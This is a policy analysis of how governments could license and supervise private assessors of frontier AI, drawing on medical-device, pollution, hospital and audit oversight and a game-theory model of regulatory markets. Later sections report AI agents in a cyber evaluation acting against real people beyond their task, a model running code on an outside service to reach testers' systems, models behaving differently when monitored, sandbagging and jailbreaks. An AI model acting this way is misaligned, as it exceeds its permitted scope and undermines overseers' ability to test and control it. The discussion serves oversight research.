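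For a small pilot this may be a reasonable trade. Developers join voluntarily, and their reward is modest, since they can use verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, in consultation with a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. By then the programme will have run for at most 15 months, including the time the department takes to process applications. That might be long enough to learn whether developers sign up, but not whether the IVOs prevent rare harms. Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Ohio has a bill.

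### Europe's notified bodies

Europe has a much longer record with this kind of licensing. Since the 1990s, manufacturers of riskier medical devices have hired a "notified body", usually a private company, to assess their devices before sale. A national authority in each member state decides which organisations may act as notified bodies. Manufacturers can choose a notified body in another member state, and its certificate is valid throughout the European Union, so a lenient authority in one country can put patients in all of them at risk.

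The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large, long-established German testing company. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010. Out-Law cites a European Commission estimate that 400,000 women worldwide had received them. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reported that a French appeal court had cleared TÜV Rheinland of wrongdoing, but a higher court later overturned the ruling.

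TÜV Rheinland would have done well in almost any check of credentials. Its inspection method was weak because PIP knew when inspectors were coming and could hide the industrial silicone. Notified bodies were entitled to make unannounced visits, but in most cases they hadn't, according to a Commission document quoted by Out-Law. An authority could have spotted this without knowing much about silicone, if it had someone who understood how companies cheat inspectors and asked whether the notified body's routine would catch a manufacturer that did. AI licensing raises similar questions, such as how an IVO makes sure the model it tests is the one the developer releases.

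A second case did depend on technical judgment. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as the maker of a fictitious metal-on-metal hip implant, modelled on one that its manufacturer had already recalled. Some notified bodies were nevertheless willing to approve it. The journalists couldn't tell whether these bodies had failed to understand the paperwork or wanted the business, but either would have been a good reason to refuse them a licence. The journalists didn't need to know more about hips than the notified bodies did, because other people had already shown the design to be dangerous.

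An AI licensing agency could borrow this approach. Suppose experts hide a different flaw in each of ten models, and the agency licenses only applicants that find at least eight. An applicant with a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw would pass about 93 percent of the time, while one with a 50 percent chance would pass about 5 percent of the time. (Both figures assume that finding one flaw doesn't make finding another more likely.) Officials could mark the test without understanding how the applicants found the flaws. But experts would still have to build the models, and they could hide only kinds of flaw that experts already know about. Applicants might also try harder in the test than they would with paying clients.

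### Whether expertise made the difference

European governments responded to the PIP scandal by checking notified bodies together. These joint assessments began in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies*. Assessors from other countries and the Commission worked alongside the national authority. The assessments were voluntary at first, and the European Commission says their results helped in introducing the mandatory ones that followed under a regulation adopted that September. The same regulation clarified the criteria for notified bodies, according to EUbusiness' *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013), and a separate recommendation set out what the bodies should do in their audits.

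The number of notified bodies then fell. Clinica reported in August 2015 that Switzerland had gone from five to three and might soon have two. After the EU passed a new medical devices regulation in 2017, every notified body had to apply again. *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024), by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, counts 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. The number grew mostly because authorities were working through the new applications, so the growth doesn't show that standards slipped.

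Stricter licensing probably removed some weak notified bodies, but the figures don't show how many left because assessors had found fault with their work. Some may have decided that the new requirements cost too much. Clinica mentions two members of Team-NB that had decided not to meet the standards in the association's own code of conduct. The fall in the number of notified bodies also doesn't show that devices became safer. In the European Commission's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* (2014), the commissioner for consumer policy said that Europeans were safer than when the scandal broke and that control of notified bodies had tightened, but the commissioner was judging the Commission's own programme.

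Expertise probably helped, but it is even harder to say how much of any improvement came from it rather than from independence or motivation. Joint assessments gave national authorities access to more specialists, but they also brought in outsiders with less reason to protect a local company, and they came at the same time as clearer rules and strong political pressure. The PIP case suggests that some authorities could have done better with the knowledge they already had. The hip test suggests that some also needed better technical judgment, or at least a way to test the judgment of the companies they licensed.

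Strict licensing may also have slowed approvals. For 2023, Team-NB's survey shows 14,539 applications under the new regulation and 4,873 certificates. The regulation also made assessments more demanding, so licensing can't be the whole explanation. But a similar backlog would be a serious problem for AI because developers replace their models so quickly.

### Accreditation and borrowed experts

Supporters of licensing can reply that a government doesn't need to judge methods itself, because it can rely on accreditation. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory or certifier meets a published standard, usually an international one, and the government licenses those that pass. TechNet, a technology industry group, told California's Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that the state should build on the work of established standards bodies instead of creating new organisations. The signed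 law partly adopts this approach by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

Accreditation is a good way to check credentials, since the general standards already cover independence, record-keeping and staff training. It can also test methods when a field agrees on the right answer. For example, an accreditor can send a laboratory a water sample with a known amount of lead and see whether the laboratory reports the correct figure. Nobody can yet do the same for a model's bioweapon risk, because there are no agreed tests. TechNet was itself one of the four groups that complained about the lack of comprehensive standards for AI audits. The Chamber of Commerce praised standards bodies for bringing together thousands of experts "over many years", but the models a standard was written for would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

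Borrowing experts is more promising, though much depends on where they come from. Europe's joint assessors come mostly from other authorities that do the same job and have no clients to please. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. An engineer from one company may notice if a rule favours another, but all the companies could benefit from criteria that let in undemanding IVOs. Some of the safety experts may work for organisations that want to become IVOs. The agency should still listen to both groups, because they know things its own staff probably don't, but it needs someone who can tell when their advice is self-serving.

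Connecticut is also bringing in an outside expert. Its earlier act requires the attorney general to appoint a technology fellow, in partnership with a nonprofit, to help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy. But the Department of Consumer Protection approves the IVOs, and the act doesn't require the fellow to help with those approvals.

Outside specialists can do most of a methods review, but an official still has to choose them, ask them the right questions and decide what to do when they disagree. That takes a few permanent staff who understand testing, far fewer than a government would need to test every model itself. European law now combines outside experts with permanent staff. The European Commission notes that experts from elsewhere in Europe take part when national authorities designate notified bodies. The medical devices regulation, as reprinted by MedDeviceGuide,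 also requires each authority to have enough "competent personnel permanently available". Neither SB 813 nor Connecticut's pilot sets a similar requirement for the agency that will grant the licences.

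## Detecting a private regulator that has gone easy on its clients

A private regulator that deserved its licence may still go easy on the developers that pay it. AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically choose their own assessors under the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes, so a reputation for leniency may bring in business. Leniency also saves money, because an assessor that has already decided to pass a model has little reason to run expensive tests.

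A private regulator can go easy on its clients without being bribed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

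If five frontier developers share three private regulators, each regulator has one or two clients and could lose half or all of its income by failing one. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of almost any single client. A private regulator also has reasons to be strict, since it wants to keep its licence and some developers may want a certificate that customers trust. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history suggests even those markets need regulatory oversight.

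### Four ways to look for leniency

A supervisor can read a private regulator's paperwork, compare outcomes across regulators, repeat a sample of the regulator's checks, or plant known faults to see whether the regulator finds them. Each method takes more knowledge of AI than the one before it.

An ordinary auditor reading the paperwork might find missing records, a tester who owns shares in a client, or a report that lists 200 hours of testing when the staff logged 40. But the auditor probably won't notice that the tests were too easy, and a private regulator that invents results can also fake the records.

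Comparing outcomes takes a statistician. If one private regulator's clients have twice as many accidents as another's, or if it approves a far larger share of the models it reviews, the supervisor has a reason to look closer. But the difference may only be due to the two regulators having different kinds of clients. For rare catastrophes, the supervisor will have almost no outcomes to compare.

A back-check repeats one of the private regulator's own checks, so it must be done by someone who could have done the original. The result is much easier to interpret than a difference in accident rates, because both testers examined the same thing.

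Planting faults takes the most knowledge, because someone has to build a model with a hidden flaw that is realistic enough to be informative and hard enough to find. A licensing agency can test applicants this way openly, but a test of a regulator's everyday work has to be secret, as the journalists' test with a fictitious hip implant was. The supervisor would have to pose as a developer or persuade a real one to submit the altered model as its own.

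Rivals and employees may also report a lax regulator, but the supervisor would still need one of these methods to check their claims.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on back-checks comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their pollution. The written rules for auditors seemed strict. Members of each four-person audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences or engineering, the state regulator recertified the teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

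But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the factories, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The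 most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some factories that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

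A statistician might have become suspicious without visiting a factory, because 73 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. This could have been innocent, for example if factories were spending just enough on pollution control to comply. But only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range, which made innocent explanations much less plausible.

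The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the state regulator reserving its harshest punishments, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for factories far above the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected a serious penalty.

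The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to separate because the bonus started a year later. Pollution readings reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it made auditors more honest. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors could earn the bonus. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own, since auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if someone had recently back-checked one of their clients.

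Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not monitored can keep the money without becoming stricter, and one who faces back-checks but still relies on the factory for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules. They clearly knew how to measure pollution, so stricter credential checks would not have solved the problem. The back-checkers needed the same skills as the auditors and used the same equipment and procedures. The whole package cost about $1,300 per factory, including the costs to factories and auditors, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to pick the auditors.

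### Hospital inspections repeated within 60 days

American hospitals can qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, by passing an inspection by an approved private accreditor. About four in five participating hospitals do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has long checked the accreditors by having state inspectors visit a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection. The state inspectors don't know what the accreditor found.

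CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives a "disparity rate", the share of these repeat inspections in which the accreditor missed a serious problem that the state found. In the 2019 fiscal year, state inspectors visited 99 hospitals and found serious problems at 48. The accreditors had missed at least one of these problems at 42 hospitals, so the disparity rate was 42 percent. The next year's rate was 45 percent, based on 40 hospitals visited before the pandemic stopped the programme.

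These rates overstate how well the accreditors found serious problems, because they include hospitals that had none. At 88 percent of the hospitals where the state found serious problems in 2019, the accreditor had missed at least some of them.

In other ways the disparity rate is too harsh. An accreditor that finds four of a hospital's five serious problems counts the same as one that finds none. A problem that arose between the two visits also counts as one the accreditor missed. Many of the disagreements concerned the building, including fire safety, rather than medical care. Home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes and have no building to inspect, had disparity rates of only 8 and 12 percent. CMS itself warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor is doing poor work.

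Small samples make it hard to judge individual accreditors. DNV's rate rose from 43 percent in 2019 to 67 percent in 2020, but chance could easily explain a change from three of seven hospitals to six of nine.

The repeat inspections were still far more informative than the paperwork. CMS also scored accreditors on tasks such as keeping accurate records and sending hospitals their results on time. Average scores from 2017 to 2019 ranged from 85 to 99 percent, so an official who had only these scores would have thought the accreditors were excellent. CMS stopped using the measures in 2020, after recognising that they were "administrative in nature" and did not assess how well accreditors carried out inspections.

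CMS is nevertheless giving up the repeat inspections. Under a rule it issued in June 2026, state inspectors will accompany accreditors and watch them work, according to ASHE, an association for hospital engineers. The change is meant to reduce the burden on hospitals and takes effect in June 2027, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. An observer can judge an inspector's technique, and both see the hospital on the same day. But accreditors will know when someone is watching, so observation can show that they are able to do a good inspection but is a poor way to find out whether they do one when they are alone.

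### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

Accounting firms are another group of private checkers paid by the companies they check. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect them. The board annually inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion of the client's accounts.

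A PCAOB inspection reviews the auditor's work but does not repeat the whole audit. PCAOB (2026) explains in its inspection report on Deloitte that a serious deficiency means the auditor's evidence was too weak, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong.

Serious deficiencies have been common in inspected audits. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) reports that, according to PCAOB, the rate across all inspected firms rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2022 and 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so typical audits are probably better than these figures suggest.

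Reviewing an audit requires knowing how to do one, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has employed people who used to work for the biggest accounting firms. Their experience gives the board the skill it needs but creates another conflict of interest. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that Congress ask whether these staff stayed out of inspections of their former employers.

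The skill is also expensive. Inspections employ the vast majority of the board's staff, and its 2026 budget was $362.1 million (PCAOB, 2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, must still approve that budget (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

In August 2026 the board published surprisingly good results for the Big Four, the firms that audit about 80 percent of the American stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The 2025 rate is based on 64 audits at each firm. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give 2025 rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG.

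Either the firms had improved quickly or the inspectors had become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. It favors leniency as the explanation, partly because of what had happened to the board, but calls this speculative. The House had voted to abolish the board, although the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC had then replaced all but one of the board's five members, cut its budget and required a substantial reduction in staff.

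EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. The difference could mean that the biggest firms had improved, or that the board was going easy on the most influential ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. A lower deficiency rate is hard to interpret without an independent check on the inspectors. Expertise alone would not solve that problem, because skilled inspectors can be lenient for the same reasons as skilled auditors.

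### How much work back-checks save

The people who checked Gujarat's auditors, America's hospital accreditors and the Big Four accounting firms needed about as much skill per check as the people they checked, but they did far fewer checks. In Gujarat, back-checkers repeated 20 percent of the readings. State inspectors repeated about 7 percent of the accreditors' hospital inspections in 2019.

Simple arithmetic shows why a small sample can be enough. Suppose a private regulator wrongly passes a fraction f of the things it checks, and every back-check of a wrong pass exposes it. The probability that n random back-checks find at least one wrong pass is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 29 percent, as in Gujarat, ten back-checks have a 97 percent chance of finding one. If f is 5 percent, the chance falls to 40 percent, and the supervisor needs 59 back-checks to reach 95 percent. (How high the chance needs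 to be depends partly on how severely the supervisor punishes a lax regulator.)

The number of back-checks a supervisor needs hardly depends on how many checks the private regulator does, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A regulator that does 10,000 checks a year needs about as many back-checks as one that does 1,000. The supervisor of a large industry can therefore avoid most of the work of regulating it directly.

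Frontier AI is a much smaller industry. A private regulator with two clients that each release three major models a year would make only six overall assessments. If it wrongly passes one of the six, a single random back-check has a 1 in 6 chance of catching the error. To be sure of catching it, the supervisor would have to repeat all six, doing as much testing as the private regulator did.

The supervisor could instead sample the thousands of individual tests within each assessment. Repeating 59 of them would be a good way to find out whether the private regulator had invented results. But it wouldn't show whether the regulator had chosen the right tests or drawn a sensible conclusion from them.

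### Repeating an evaluation of an AI model

Gujarat's back-checkers could arrive at a factory without warning and take a sample from the chimney, but an AI back-checker would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. It would also need the same version of the model that the private regulator tested, possibly with its safeguards switched off, and a record of how the regulator ran the tests. If the developer has since updated the model, a different result may be due to the update rather than to any fault in the regulator's work.

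At least one government has obtained access to frontier AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, says it had studied more than 30 of them by the end of 2025 and describes its access to the top models as "priority". It has more than 30 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers might give less help to a supervisor looking for lax regulators, since a developer that passed a lenient test has no reason to want a second one.

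A supervisor could repeat some evaluations with fairly little effort. In one common test, testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers took to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Even if the time has risen a good deal since, a supervisor could run many such tests.

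Tests of dangerous abilities are more demanding. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October. A back-checking team would need similar security even if it repeated only two or three of these tests a year, so a smaller sample would save little of that cost.

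### When two honest testers disagree

Two competent people who measured the same chimney in Gujarat a few days apart should have got similar readings, but equally competent people attacking the same AI model may get different results, because the outcome depends on how hard they try.

Suppose a tester is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work and takes seven hours on average. A private regulator that stops after two hours will find nothing 75 percent of the time, while a back-checker who works for 20 hours will find a jailbreak 94 percent of the time. Most of the regulator's clean results would then fail the back-check, even if it had done the two hours of testing it promised. The UK government also said in its announcement that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a back-checker who worked long enough could probably make any private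 regulator look lax.

The supervisor could partly address this problem by specifying how long a test should take and what tools testers should have. A back-check with the same limits would be a fairer comparison, although setting realistic limits takes expertise in testing. Testers also differ in talent, so a supervisor would need several comparisons before accusing a private regulator of laziness.

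Scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI built an automated monitor for cheating and revised it several times, but says its count of detected attempts is still a lower bound. An official who compares two scores without looking at how the model got them may mistake cheating for ability, or blame a private regulator for a difference the model caused.

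### Models that recognise a test

A back-check can find a mistake only if the second tester gets a different result from the first. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both testers may give it the same good score. The supervisor would then have no reason to suspect either result.

Factories can do something similar. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The back-checkers avoided this by arriving unannounced. A surprise visit to an AI company may not help, because the model could recognise the test from the questions.

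Recent findings suggest that this problem is getting worse. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warned in *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May, that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December AISI had found in its own tests that many of the properties that let people catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

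The December report is mainly about monitoring AI agents while they work, rather than checking private regulators, but testers and monitors rely on some of the same evidence, including the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a back-checker will find it harder to tell whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or was holding back. Hiring more back-checkers who use the same methods would not help much.

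Planted faults avoid part of this difficulty because the supervisor knows the right answer in advance. AISI has tried something similar. In December 2025 it published the results of an "auditing game", in which investigators look for behaviour that someone else has hidden in a model. AISI says it used the game to compare ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

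If a supervisor used altered models regularly, private regulators would learn what kinds of flaw to expect, so the researchers who planted the flaws would have to keep inventing new kinds. Even a private regulator that found every planted flaw might miss a natural one, since nobody knows how closely a model trained to hide an ability resembles one that has started hiding an ability by itself.

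## How good the government's own detection must be

A supervisor that uses back-checks or planted faults will catch some lax regulators and miss others. How many it has to catch depends on how much a private regulator saves by being lax and how much it would lose if caught. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for regulatory markets in AI using evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people tend to copy whoever is doing best.

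### Developers in a race

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 developers. Each regulator chooses either high effort, which means paying for good tools and staff, or low effort. The detection rate is the chance that a regulator catches an unsafe developer. For a high-effort regulator this rate, p_h, is 0.6 in most of the examples, and for a low-effort regulator the rate, p_l, is usually zero. High effort costs more, so it earns less profit. Bova and colleagues set the high-effort profit, r_h, at −1 and the low-effort profit, r_l, at 0, which makes the profit gap 1.

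The developers compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a developer that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 percent chance of losing the prize to a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

Suppose the prize, averaged over the length of the race, is worth 100 and safety costs 1. With nobody checking, two safe developers can each expect 49 and two unsafe ones 30, so both are better off if both are safe. But a safe developer racing an unsafe one loses the race and still pays for safety, so it ends up with −1. Bova and colleagues call the range of risks where this happens the "dilemma zone".

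With a high-effort regulator, however, a safe developer racing an unsafe one can expect 39, because the regulator will probably slow its rival down. If the developer were unsafe too, it could expect only about 25.

Developers see how much effort their regulator makes before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe and some are always unsafe. The most important are the conditional developers, which are safe only if their regulator makes a high effort.

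### Bounties and vigilant payments

The government in the model can't see which regulators make an effort. If it paid all of them the same amount, low effort would still be more profitable. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two payments that depend on results.

Under a bounty scheme, the government pays a regulator an amount g for catching unsafe developers. This looks efficient because the government pays only for success. Under a "vigilant" scheme, the government pays g to every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe developer.

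With a payment of 1.2, the formulas in the paper give regulators these expected profits:

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high effort | Bounty, low effort | Vigilant, high effort | Vigilant, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when well watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

No bounty is large enough to sustain high effort by regulators. A bounty above about 1.7 would make high effort worthwhile against developers that are always unsafe. But developers would learn to be conditional, behaving safely only under high-effort regulators, who would then catch nobody and earn no bounties. Low effort would become more profitable, and once regulators stopped trying, the conditional developers would become unsafe again. In the simulations, regulators learned not to invest, and developers in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe.

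Vigilant payments solve this problem by rewarding a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, even when it catches nobody. In the bottom row of the table, high effort now earns 0.2 and low effort earns nothing. High-effort regulators became common in the simulations, though not universal. While every regulator makes a high effort, conditional developers act the same as always-safe ones, so the always-safe type can spread by chance. Low effort then earns 1.2 against 0.2 for high effort, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe developers return.

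### The smallest payment that works

The minimum vigilant payment comes from the bottom row of the table. A high-effort regulator's conditional clients are safe, so it keeps the payment and earns r_h + g. A low-effort regulator's clients are unsafe, and it keeps the payment only if it catches them. Bova and colleagues give its expected profit as r_l + g·p_l². The detection rate, p_l, is squared, apparently because the regulator has to catch both developers in a race.

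High effort is the better choice if

r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

If low-effort regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the profit gap. If they catch half of unsafe developers, the payment has to exceed 1.33 times the gap, because a low-effort regulator sometimes keeps it.

The formula also assumes that whenever a low-effort regulator misses an unsafe developer, the government finds out and can withdraw the regulator's payment. In *Both eyes open*, a revised version published in a physics journal, Bova (2024) explains that to withdraw payments "the government must monitor AI incidents". Monitoring incidents could work well for car crashes, but not for a model that could help someone make a toxin and has not done so yet.

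### When the government misses things too

Neither version of the paper works out what happens if the government overlooks some misses, but the calculation is short. Suppose it discovers a miss with probability q, and low-effort regulators never catch anyone. A low-effort regulator then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q. High effort is the better choice if

r_h + g > r_l + (1 − q)g

or

g > (r_l − r_h) / q.

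With a profit gap of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if the government discovers every miss, 2 if it discovers half of them, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. The payment of 1.2 in the paper's main example works only if the government discovers more than 83 percent of misses.

Suppose careful evaluation costs a private regulator $5 million a year more per client than careless evaluation. A government that discovers one miss in ten would have to offer more than $50 million a year per client, and would pay the full amount to every good regulator. If it learned of misses only from disasters, and an unsafe developer had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, it would have to offer more than $500 million.

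A rich government could perhaps afford the smaller of these sums. But money stops helping if the government can't tell good regulators from lax ones. Suppose it wrongly blames a good regulator with probability f, and the most it can take from a regulator is V. This could include a withdrawn payment, a fine, and the future profits that go with a licence. A good regulator then expects to lose fV and a lax one qV. High effort is the better choice if

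r_h − fV > r_l − qV

or

(q − f)V > r_l − r_h.

Some examples, again with a profit gap of 1:

| Chance of catching a lax regulator (q) | Chance of blaming a good one (f) | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no amount is enough |

An official who knew nothing about AI could catch half of all lax regulators by tossing a coin, but would also punish half of the good ones. Regulators would then gain nothing by making an effort, however severe the punishment. The government therefore needs some ability to tell good work from bad, whatever its budget.

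How well the supervisor must detect laxity depends on V, because q − f must exceed the profit gap divided by V. V is limited because a government can't take more from a company than the company has. If a red-teaming start-up is worth $20 million and would save $2 million a year by being lax, the supervisor's chance of punishing it must be more than 10 percentage points higher in a year when it is lax than in a year when it is careful. This is a fairly low bar, but a supervisor with little skill in testing could still fail to meet it.

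Suppose again that a tester takes seven hours on average to find a jailbreak. A good regulator tests for two hours, while a lax one does no testing and reports that it found nothing. A back-checker who works for 20 hours, and blames the regulator for any jailbreak it missed, will catch the lax regulator 94 percent of the time. But because honest testers can disagree, the back-checker will also blame the good regulator 71 percent of the time. The difference is about 23 percentage points, so V must be more than four times the profit gap.

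Limiting the back-checker to two hours seems fairer, but it makes a single check less informative. The back-checker would blame the good regulator 19 percent of the time and the lax one 25 percent, so V would have to exceed 16 times the gap. Repeating the comparison on many models would help.

Wrongful blame also drives good regulators away. If V is 10 and the government blames a good regulator 40 percent of the time, the regulator expects to lose 4 and would need a payment of at least 5 to cover that loss and the cost of high effort. Bova similarly warns, in an appendix on fining negligent auditors, that probably nobody will enter the market if good auditors are likely to receive large fines.

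Under most of the proposals for AI, developers pay the regulators, so the government has no payment for vigilance to withdraw. The threat must instead be loss of the licence or some other penalty, such as legal liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) considers having insurers or regulators pay instead of developers, but finds little evidence on how well such alternatives work and doesn't recommend any particular one.

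### The comparison with direct regulation

Bova and colleagues also compare a regulatory market with a government that checks developers itself. They give the government the same 60 percent detection rate as a high-effort private regulator. In the dilemma zone, the government does better because it never becomes complacent and so deters all the unsafe developers.

But the government also kept checking in cases where the model treats faster development as worth the risk, which slowed developers down. Private regulators mostly stopped checking in those cases, since they couldn't deter unsafe developers and would lose their payment for missing some. Bova and colleagues write that regulatory markets do better here "because they can fail". They prefer the market overall because a government often won't know whether it is in the dilemma zone.

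This comparison can't show whether a government with too little expertise should outsource regulation, because it gives both sides the same detection rate, which removes the expertise gap. A government with a lower rate would deter fewer unsafe developers, though it would also slow down fewer of the developers that are better left alone in the model.

Oddly, the government detects only 60 percent of unsafe developers when it regulates them directly, but as a supervisor it discovers every one that a private regulator missed. This makes sense if an accident later reveals that the developer was unsafe. If the supervisor instead had to examine developers itself, with the same 60 percent success rate, the vigilant payment would have to exceed about 1.7 rather than 1.

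The preference for the market also depends on how the model measures what is good for society. The basic version adds up the developers' payoffs, so a disaster matters only because a developer loses its prize. Few people outside the companies would accept that standard. Under this measure, if skipping safety makes developers four times as fast, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones unless the chance of disaster is above 75 percent.

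In a later step, Bova and colleagues account for the harm that disasters can do to outsiders. When this harm is as large as 20 percent of the benefits of getting AI sooner, regulatory markets look much more valuable. But once the harm is large enough, slowing developers too much is no longer an important concern. That concern was the main objection to direct regulation, so the markets' advantage over it should also shrink.

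Bova and colleagues describe regulatory markets and government regulation as complements rather than substitutes, because vigilant payments require governments that are "knowledgeable about cutting-edge AI deployments" and able to monitor developers independently. In 2023 they called government monitoring "likely essential" to a working market, and in the 2024 version they dropped the word "likely".

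### Collusion between regulator and developer

Regulators in the model may be lazy, but they never make secret deals with developers. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such deals could outweigh anything the government offers. An older branch of economics studies this problem. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal article 1986) examines a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In a regulatory market, the government is the principal, the private regulator is the supervisor, and the developer is the agent.

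In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The factory owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the worker can't do the engineer any secret favours, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner learns as much as if he had inspected the parts himself.

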